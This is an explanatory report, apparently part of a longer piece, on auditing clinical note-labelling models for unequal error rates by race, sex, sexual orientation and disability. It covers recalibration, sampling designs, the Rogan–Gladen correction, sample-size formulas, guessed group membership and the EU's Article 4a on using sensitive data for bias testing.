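The auditors then removed the gap by recalibration, which adjusts a program's scores after training and can move patients across the cutoff for a flag. A common form of recalibration converts each score to log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and then applies this formula:

new log-odds = intercept + slope × old log-odds

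Changing the intercept moves every patient's score in the same direction. For example, an intercept of 0.5 with a slope of 1 turns a score of 0.38 into about 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.5, this has the same effect as lowering the cutoff to 0.38. Changing the slope makes the scores more or less extreme. Changing only the slope can't move anyone across a cutoff of 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays the same whatever the slope.

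Tipton and colleagues group the audit with studies that developed separate programs or thresholds for Black and White patients. This remedy is closely related to the threshold adjustment that Xue and colleagues tried for stigmatizing language. The recalibrations eliminated the gap in the false-negative rate and barely changed the other error rates.

That result is plausible because many missed patients had scores not far below the cutoff. In *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, the program found 56% of cases with a cutoff of 0.60, 78% at 0.50 and 86% at 0.35. Lowering the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.35 would find about 50 more of the 628 patients who reported misuse and wrongly flag roughly 75 more of the other 53,467. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms if a flag only prompts a nurse to ask about opioids.

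### Why recalibration may fail

In 2022, researchers at Loyola University Chicago had much less success with a program that detects unhealthy alcohol use. It underestimated the risk for Hispanic trauma patients compared with non-Hispanic White trauma patients. Among medical and surgical patients, it underestimated the risk for Black patients compared with White patients and for people aged 18 to 44 compared with older people. The researchers tried recalibrating the intercept, the slope or both, but the measures of bias improved little or not at all.

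The missed patients' scores may explain the different results. Suppose two programs each miss 32 of 100 Black patients at a cutoff of 0.5. In the first program, 20 of the 32 score between 0.35 and 0.5, so lowering the cutoff to 0.35 leaves only 12 missed. In the second, only three do, so the same change leaves 29 missed. The patients still missed may have notes with nothing useful in them, which recalibration can't fix.

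Alcohol misuse may also be harder to identify from the notes than opioid misuse. A mention of heroin strongly suggests opioid misuse, while a mention of alcohol may describe anything from an occasional glass of wine to dependence. Recalibration with a positive slope cannot fix a program that ranks many heavy drinkers below moderate ones, because it doesn't change the order of patients within a group.

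The apparent effect of recalibration also depends on the measure used. An AUC calculated within one group depends only on how patients rank, so recalibration leaves it unchanged. A false-negative rate changes only if patients cross the cutoff. Recalibration can make a group's average predicted risk more accurate while changing almost none of the labels.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a difference in performance between groups doesn't necessarily mean a model misestimates the risk for any of them, and that forcing equal performance can directly cause harm. Suppose clinicians document drug use clearly for one group and vaguely for another. A model might correctly give many patients in the second group a 40% chance of using drugs. With a cutoff of 50%, it would miss all the drug users among these patients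 even though its scores were accurate. Lowering the cutoff to include these patients would add three false labels for every two correct ones.

Whether equalizing the false-negative rate is worthwhile depends on what happens to a labelled patient. It may be reasonable if staff privately offer the patient help, but much less so if the program writes "drug user" in the record. Because that label carries stigma, equalizing the rate can expose more people in the disadvantaged group to it.

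*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* tested SMART-AI, a later program that screens patients for several kinds of substance misuse. The program had similar false-negative and false-positive rates for Black and White patients, but 29% of its positive labels were wrong for Black patients, compared with 22% for White patients. It also needed recalibrating when the prevalence of substance misuse changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a hospital can't assume that one adjustment will keep working.

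### Applying the findings to sexual orientation and disability

Clinicians routinely ask about drug use and often record a negative answer, such as "denies illicit drugs", but they rarely write that a patient is straight. A false-positive rate for drug use is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would label a straight patient gay when the note does not mention orientation. To measure that, researchers would need notes on patients who had stated their orientation elsewhere. They could select notes that contain a suspected cue, such as an HIV test, and check whether removing the cue changes the label.

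They would also need to compare how often the cue appears in each group's notes, since the alcohol shortcut affected men more partly because drinking appeared more often in their notes.

Whether a model is using a shortcut to label disability depends on how the label is defined. "Uses a cane" is direct evidence that a patient uses a mobility aid, but a model that infers from it that the patient is unable to work is guessing. Researchers would need to test whether an instruction such as "extract only what is explicitly stated" prevents such guesses without making the model miss limitations that clinicians describe indirectly. The drug-use experiments didn't measure whether the instruction made models miss indirect descriptions.

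Recalibration would require reliable answers from enough patients in each group, and evidence that the missed patients have scores close to the cutoff. This will be difficult for sexual orientation, because few patients answer questions about it and those who do may differ from those who don't. If a bisexual woman's notes never mention her orientation, her score may be no higher than a straight woman's, in which case lowering the cutoff enough to find her would also label many straight women bisexual.

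## How to audit a labelling model for unequal errors

Few published studies report a labelling model's error rates by group, and the rates can change with the hospital, the notes and the model's instructions. A hospital therefore has to test a model on its own records to find out whether it works equally well for all its patients. The steps below are in the order an auditor would take them. Most come from epidemiology, where researchers have long worked with imperfect tests for disease.

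### Define the label and its use

The auditor begins by writing down who should get the label and how it will be used. "Disabled" is too vague to score, but two annotators could apply "used a wheelchair at an appointment in the past 12 months" in the same way. The definition has to come before the results, because loosening it afterwards can raise a model's score when the model hasn't changed, as happened in the mobility study by Liu and colleagues.

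The auditor should decide in advance which groups to compare, which error matters most and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes the model look fair. Anadria and colleagues found 24 studies that tested the fairness of language processing on patient data, and in most of them the researchers gave no reasons for their methods.

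### Get reference labels from patients

The best reference labels are patients' own recent answers to a confidential survey, because they include attributes missing from the records. Two annotators then read the same patients' complete records, without seeing the model's labels, and note whether each record states the attribute. Patients who fear discrimination may not answer the survey, so the auditor should report the response rate for each group where possible.

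Group membership should also come from patients. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compared the race and ethnicity in US health records with Census Bureau data. Switching to the Census Bureau's categories raised the measured rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients by 3.3 percentage points and lowered their rate of rhinitis by 4.8 points, because it changed which patients were counted in the group. A model's error rates could shift in the same way, yet most of the 24 fairness studies did not report where their group labels came from.

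### Sample records with and without search terms

A random sample contains few cases of a rare attribute. If 2% of patients have a condition, 500 random records will include about ten of them. A program that finds nine of the ten has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 60% to 99.5%, according to *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*. The paper recommends reading a larger share of the records that the program labelled positive, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

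*A strategy for validation of variables* describes a similar approach in the US veterans' health system. One program labelled 825,413 colonoscopies normal and 1,013,630 abnormal, and 97% of the labels in each category were correct. Those figures imply that it found 96.3% of the normal colonoscopies. Missed cases were easy to estimate because the two categories were almost equally common.

Missed cases are much harder to estimate for a rare attribute. In this invented example, 10,000 patients belong to one group, and annotators read 300 records that the model labelled and 300 that it did not:

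| Model's output | Patients | Records read | Have the attribute | Estimate for all patients in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 790 | 300 | 266 | 700 |
| Not labelled | 9,210 | 300 | 10 | 307 |

After scaling each row up to its full size, the model found an estimated 700 of 1,007 cases, or 70%. The unscaled counts from the records read, 266 of 276, would give 96%. The interval around the 70% estimate is wide, from roughly 56% to 82%, because each of the ten missed cases represents about 31 patients. Reading more of the labelled records would hardly narrow it.

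Dividing the unlabelled records by search term helps annotators find missed cases. Records that contain a broad term such as "partner" probably include more missed cases than the rest, so annotators should read more of those records. They should also read some records that contain none of the terms, because cases the search missed can be found only there.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used this design on 5,018,079 police reports of Texas car crashes. A keyword search for pregnancy flagged 6,840 reports. A model read all of these and 499,306 of the others, and people checked a sample of its answers. The model confirmed 5,333 of the flagged reports. The final estimate was 5,467, after correcting for the model's errors and for reports the search didn't flag. The search had therefore missed very little. A search for sexual orientation would probably miss more, because clinicians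 can describe a patient's orientation in many more ways.

Even so, the reports mentioned at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics in any year. They were also far more likely to mention a pregnancy if the driver was injured. An audit based only on the text would have given this program an almost perfect score, although the reports didn't mention most of the drivers' pregnancies.

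### Measure each stage separately

With survey answers and annotated records for the same patients, an auditor can see where each group's cases disappear. The figures below are invented:

| Stage | Gay men | Bisexual men |
|---|---|---|
| Gave this orientation in the survey | 100 | 100 |
| The record states it | 60 | 40 |
| The search terms find the statement | 57 | 32 |
| The model labels it correctly | 54 | 24 |

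A test that used only the passages found by the search would give false-negative rates of 5% for gay men and 25% for bisexual men. Measured against the survey, the rates are 46% and 76%. Retraining the model could find at most eight of the 76 missed bisexual men, and better search terms could find another eight. The hospital could find the other 60 only by asking patients.

The auditor should count false positives in the same way, among patients who said in the survey that they did not have the attribute. The auditor should also separate labels based on a misread statement from those the model assigned when the record contained nothing relevant, since the second kind suggests guessing.

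An audit should also report error rates for combined groups, such as Black women. Suppose a model fails to identify disability in 10% of disabled White women and disabled Black men, but in 30% of disabled White men and disabled Black women. If the four groups are the same size, the false-negative rate is 20% for women, men, Black patients and White patients alike, so comparing by sex and then by race would show no gap. Anadria and colleagues note that fairness research on clinical text has paid little attention to such combinations.

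### Correct the reported rates

Unequal errors can make two groups appear to differ when they do not. Suppose 10% of the patients in each group have an attribute. The model's specificity, the share of people without the attribute whom it correctly leaves unlabelled, is 0.99 in both groups. Its sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B. The model would then label 9.9% of group A and 7.9% of group B as having the attribute.

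| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the attribute | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled | 90 | 70 |
| Wrongly labelled | 9 | 9 |
| Reported rate | 9.9% | 7.9% |

A researcher who used the labels without checking them would report that the attribute is 2 percentage points more common in group A. The reported rate is the sum of the correct and wrong labels:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

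Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this is (0.099 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.089 ÷ 0.89, or 10%. For group B, it is 0.069 ÷ 0.69, also 10%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for correcting the scores that one language model gives to another's answers.

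The correction works only if it uses each group's own error rates. Using the average sensitivity of 0.80 for both groups would give corrected rates of 11.3% and 8.7%, a wider gap than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem when researchers use a model to grade two other models and assume that its error rates are the same for both. In one test on biology questions, the grader's error rates differed so much between the two models that the shared correction ranked the worse one higher, with high confidence.

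A small sample may miss a real difference in error rates between groups, so the lack of a significant difference is not a good reason to pool the rates. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the formula for each group before trusting a corrected figure. A small denominator means that the model barely distinguishes people with the attribute from people without it, and dividing by it magnifies every mistake in the estimates.

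When an attribute is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can also greatly distort the corrected rate. If 0.5% of patients have the attribute, a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 will label about 1.4% of patients as having it, and most of those labels will be wrong. An auditor who estimated the specificity as 0.995 would calculate a true rate of about 1.1%, twice the real figure. An estimate of 0.985 would give a rate below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative results to zero, but a zero produced this way means that the data are inadequate for estimating the rate. Measuring a specificity of 0.99 to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 people without the attribute.

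Similar reported rates can hide unequal errors too. In a demonstration in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, diagnosis codes found 74% of White patients with hepatitis C and 93% of non-White patients with it. The specificity was 90% and 92%. If 10% of each group had the disease, the codes would show 16.4% and 16.5%, although they missed almost four times as large a share of the White patients. (The researchers had enlarged their validation sample 100-fold for the demonstration, so their narrow intervals say little about real data.)

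The formula corrects a group's total but does not show which patients the model missed. Researchers can use it to correct a study of inequality, but a clinic cannot use it to find the patients who need a hoist.

### Calculate how many cases the audit needs

Sample sizes depend mainly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For two groups with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the approximate number is:

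true cases per group = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²

The table rounds the results and shows how many random records they require.

| Sensitivities to distinguish | True cases per group | Records per group if 10% have the attribute | Records per group if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | about 60 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | about 680 | 6,800 | 34,000 |

Most hospitals cannot realistically read 34,000 records for each group, so an audit of a rare attribute can usually detect only large gaps unless the auditors find cases more efficiently, for example through a survey. By the same formula, distinguishing a specificity of 0.99 from 0.98 takes about 2,300 people without the attribute in each group. This difference matters because a specificity of 0.98 produces twice as many false labels as 0.99.

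Auditing combinations of groups requires many more records. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations. Sixty cases in each would be 1,440 in total, which would take 72,000 random records to find at a prevalence of 2%. With 23 comparisons against one reference group, an auditor should also expect about one false alarm at the 5% level even if the model's error rates are the same for every group. It is more useful to choose in advance a few combinations where harm is most likely than to test all 24 poorly.

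### Put an interval on every gap

A sample large enough to detect a gap may still be too small to measure it precisely. If a model misses 6 of 60 cases in one group and 18 of 60 in another, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. The interval for the sex gap in the drug-use study was wider, from about 0 to 35 points.

Corrected rates need wider confidence intervals than raw ones, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Bootstrapping can account for this added uncertainty. In each of 10,000 rounds, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew a new random sample of its data, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction formula. An auditor of health records should resample whole patients instead of individual notes, because copied text makes one patient's notes resemble each other.

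Suppose the auditor in the worked example estimated the error rates from 600 random records in each group and knew the reported rates almost exactly. The corrected gap would be zero, give or take about 2.3 percentage points. The correction would remove the false gap of 2 points, but the audit still could not rule out a real gap of that size.

### When group membership is also a guess

Many hospitals do not know which groups their patients belong to, which is often why they want a labelling model. But to check whether a model misses more Asian patients, an auditor has to know which patients are Asian, and a hospital that knew this for everyone would not need the model. The auditor cannot use the model's own labels instead, because any Asian patients the model missed are not in the group it labelled Asian.

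When patients' ethnicity isn't recorded, some auditors guess it from their names. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) did this for the cancer registry of British Columbia in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*. The registry uses two fine-tuned models to decide whether a pathology report describes a tumour that it must record. It had no record of patients' ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it with ethnicolr, a program that relies on US census data, Florida voter records and Wikipedia.

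The two models together found 98% of reportable tumours for both White and non-White patients, and correctly rejected 91% and 92% of the other reports, respectively. But the program could assign an ethnicity for only 11,576 of about 30,400 test reports, and nobody knows whether the models did equally well on the rest. The researchers also combined all non-White patients, whose reports made up 11% of the usable ones, so the combined figures could hide a problem affecting only Chinese or Indigenous patients.

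The non-White group probably included about 460 reportable tumours, judging from its share of the test data. With that number, the true false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Rounding also removes detail, since false-negative rates of 1.6% and 2.4% both appear as 98% of tumours found.

Wrong guesses about which group patients belong to usually make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another group of equal size, and a program that guesses group from names puts a random fifth of each group into the other. The miss rates for the guessed groups will be 14% and 26%, so a gap of 20 points will look like 12.

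The damage can be worse if the two programs tend to fail on the same patients. In this invented example, the model misses 30 of 100 Asian patients and 90 of 900 White patients. The name-based program recognises 60 of the Asian patients, mostly recent immigrants whose notes mention an interpreter, and labels the other 40 as White.

| Patients | Number | Missed by the model | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
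| Asian | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| White | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Guessed to be Asian | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Guessed to be White | 940 | 114 | 12% |

The auditor would conclude that the model worked slightly better for Asian patients, even though it missed three times as large a share of them.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much such errors could matter. It keeps each guess about a patient's group as a probability instead of forcing the patient into one group. The estimated false-negative rate for a group is the sum of the probabilities for the patients the model missed, divided by the sum for everyone who has the attribute being labelled. If the model missed two patients whose probabilities of being Asian are 0.8 and 0.2, and the three it found have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the rate for Asian patients is 1.0 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.

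How far this estimate is from the truth depends mainly on the average error in the probabilities among the patients the model missed and the average error among those it found, both of which are unknown. Wastvedt and colleagues recalculate the rate for a range of plausible values. The auditor can then report the lowest and highest results and check whether the gap remains.

One study audited a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, using race and ethnicity guessed from names and addresses. If the guessing errors were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences between groups in the false-positive rate remained even when the guesses were quite inaccurate. If the two kinds of error were perfectly related and the estimated size of each group was off by 20%, the possible ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the audit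 could not show which group fared worst. The researchers think the two kinds of error are probably unrelated here, and treat perfectly related errors as the worst case. For an ethnicity label, related errors are much more plausible, because a family's migration history can affect both a patient's name and what clinicians write.

The method is least helpful for the smallest groups. Probabilities based on surname and address have an AUC of at least 0.93 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Wastvedt and colleagues also left Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial women out of the osteoporosis results because they could not find accurate figures on how common the disease was in these groups.

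More data about each patient may not improve guesses of race much. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, predicted race for 5.2 million US patients who had reported their own. A more flexible statistical model made better use of names and addresses, especially for minorities. Adding more than 1,000 facts about each patient, such as diagnoses and insurance, gave little further improvement, and the guesses remained noisy.

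No comparable list of names exists for sexual orientation or disability, so an auditor who guessed these attributes would need another labelling model, whose error rates would also need checking. It is better to ask a random sample of patients about themselves. With even a few hundred answers, the auditor can measure how often the guesses are wrong among patients the audited model missed and among those it found, and use these rates in place of the assumed values.

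### Check what the model relies on

Error rates show that a gap exists but not what causes it. Counterfactual tests can reveal whether the stated identity changes a label. Comparing the words that influence the model with the words annotators marked as evidence can reveal other shortcuts. Both methods cost little compared with a large survey, and they can expose a problem in a group too small for reliable error rates.

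Young and Matthews propose rules for counterfactual tests that would suit labelling models too. They recommend using several names for each group, repeating identical prompts to establish a baseline, and treating each medical case as one unit of analysis, however many times the auditor runs it. Running 50 notes 100 times each gives 50 independent pieces of evidence about how the model reads notes, not 5,000. The auditor should also state the smallest effect that the test could have detected, so that readers can tell whether a finding of no difference is reassuring or uninformative.

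### Decide which error matters most

The acceptable balance of errors depends on the consequences of the label. In the cancer registry, a missed report could mean a missing cancer case, while a false alarm takes a staff member a few minutes to deal with. The registry therefore requires its program to find 98% of reportable tumours. To reach that level, Gondara and colleagues treat a report as reportable if either of their two models flags it, although this produces more false alarms.

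A hospital that offers communication support should also put the false-negative rate, and the gap in it between groups, first, because a patient can decline an offer made by mistake. But if the program writes "bisexual" or "drug user" in a record that other staff can read, false positives do the most harm. Precision then deserves as much attention as the false-positive rate, because staff can use it to judge how far to trust a label.

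Statistics about inequality can tolerate frequent false positives and false negatives if the auditor can measure both error rates accurately in each group and correct for them. Equal error rates are not enough on their own. A model that misses 30% of the affected people in each of two groups underestimates the number affected in both, and the people it misses may be the sickest or the least outspoken.

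The auditor should then compare the whole interval with the limit set at the start. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the measured gap is 4, with an interval from −3 to 11. The gap is not statistically significant, but the model has not passed, because a gap of twice the limit is still plausible. The hospital can collect more cases, restrict the model to a less risky use or do without it.

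Another option is to let the model abstain by answering "not stated" whenever the record contains no direct evidence, which should reduce false positives. But abstention rates can also differ between groups. If the model abstains for 40% of Asian patients and 10% of Black patients, the resulting statistics may be badly skewed even if all its remaining labels are correct. The auditor should therefore report each group's abstention rate alongside its error rates.

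Asking patients is usually better than guessing, particularly before staff act on a label. The hospital should ask everyone in the clinic the same question, because asking only the patients whom the model has labelled would reveal their labels. Patients should also be able to decline, and the model should not fill in an answer for those who do.

### Repeat the audit after every change

An audit applies to one combination of model, instructions and settings. Young and Matthews call for a separate audit of each combination in use. In the drug-use experiments, for example, adding three examples to the instructions lowered the false-positive rate for both sexes but slightly widened the gap between them. A supplier's update to a model can have similar effects even if the hospital changes nothing.

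Running the old and new versions of the model on the same records makes the comparison more precise, because the auditor only has to examine the records where their labels differ. Annotators should still label some recent notes each time, because an old test set will not show how the model handles new templates or new terms for identity. Also, if developers keep adjusting the model's instructions to improve its score on the old set, that score will overstate how well the model performs.

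### What European law allows

Testing for bias requires the data that privacy law protects most strictly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, as the annotated *EU AI Act's Article 4a* explains. Information about a disability normally counts as health data. Gender identity is not listed by name, but records of a diagnosis or treatment that reveal it are also health data.

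One exception covers substantial public interests set out in law, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) uses it to allow bias testing. This regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, amends the EU's AI Act, which already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaces that rule and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital can therefore rely on Article 4a even if its labelling model is not high-risk.

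The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions in Article 4a. The first is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Counterfactual tests on invented notes use no patient data, so a hospital should probably run those first. It can then explain in its records, as another condition requires, why these tests cannot measure error rates on real patients.

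The hospital must also limit reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and document and control who has access. Other parties may not receive or access the data, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor or send patients' details to a commercial model. A hospital would need legal advice before doing either. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so an auditor who wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect new answers from patients.

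Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of bias. A hospital needs a separate legal basis for labelling patients' sexual orientation, and it cannot keep the answers from an audit to fill gaps in their records.

The article also does not require providers to test systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) notes that the amendment postponed many of their obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The permission took effect earlier so that providers could prepare.

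EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, writes that the amendment "weakens or complicates" safeguards on special categories of data. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such testing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the requirement of strict necessity, but each organisation initially judges whether its own audit meets it.

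The rules may change again, because the European Commission has proposed separate amendments to the GDPR that would add exceptions to the ban on using special categories of data, according to CED (2026), an association of European dentists. EU member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*, but the amendments are not yet law. Hospitals in the United Kingdom and the United States, where most studies of labelling models took place, must follow their own countries' rules.
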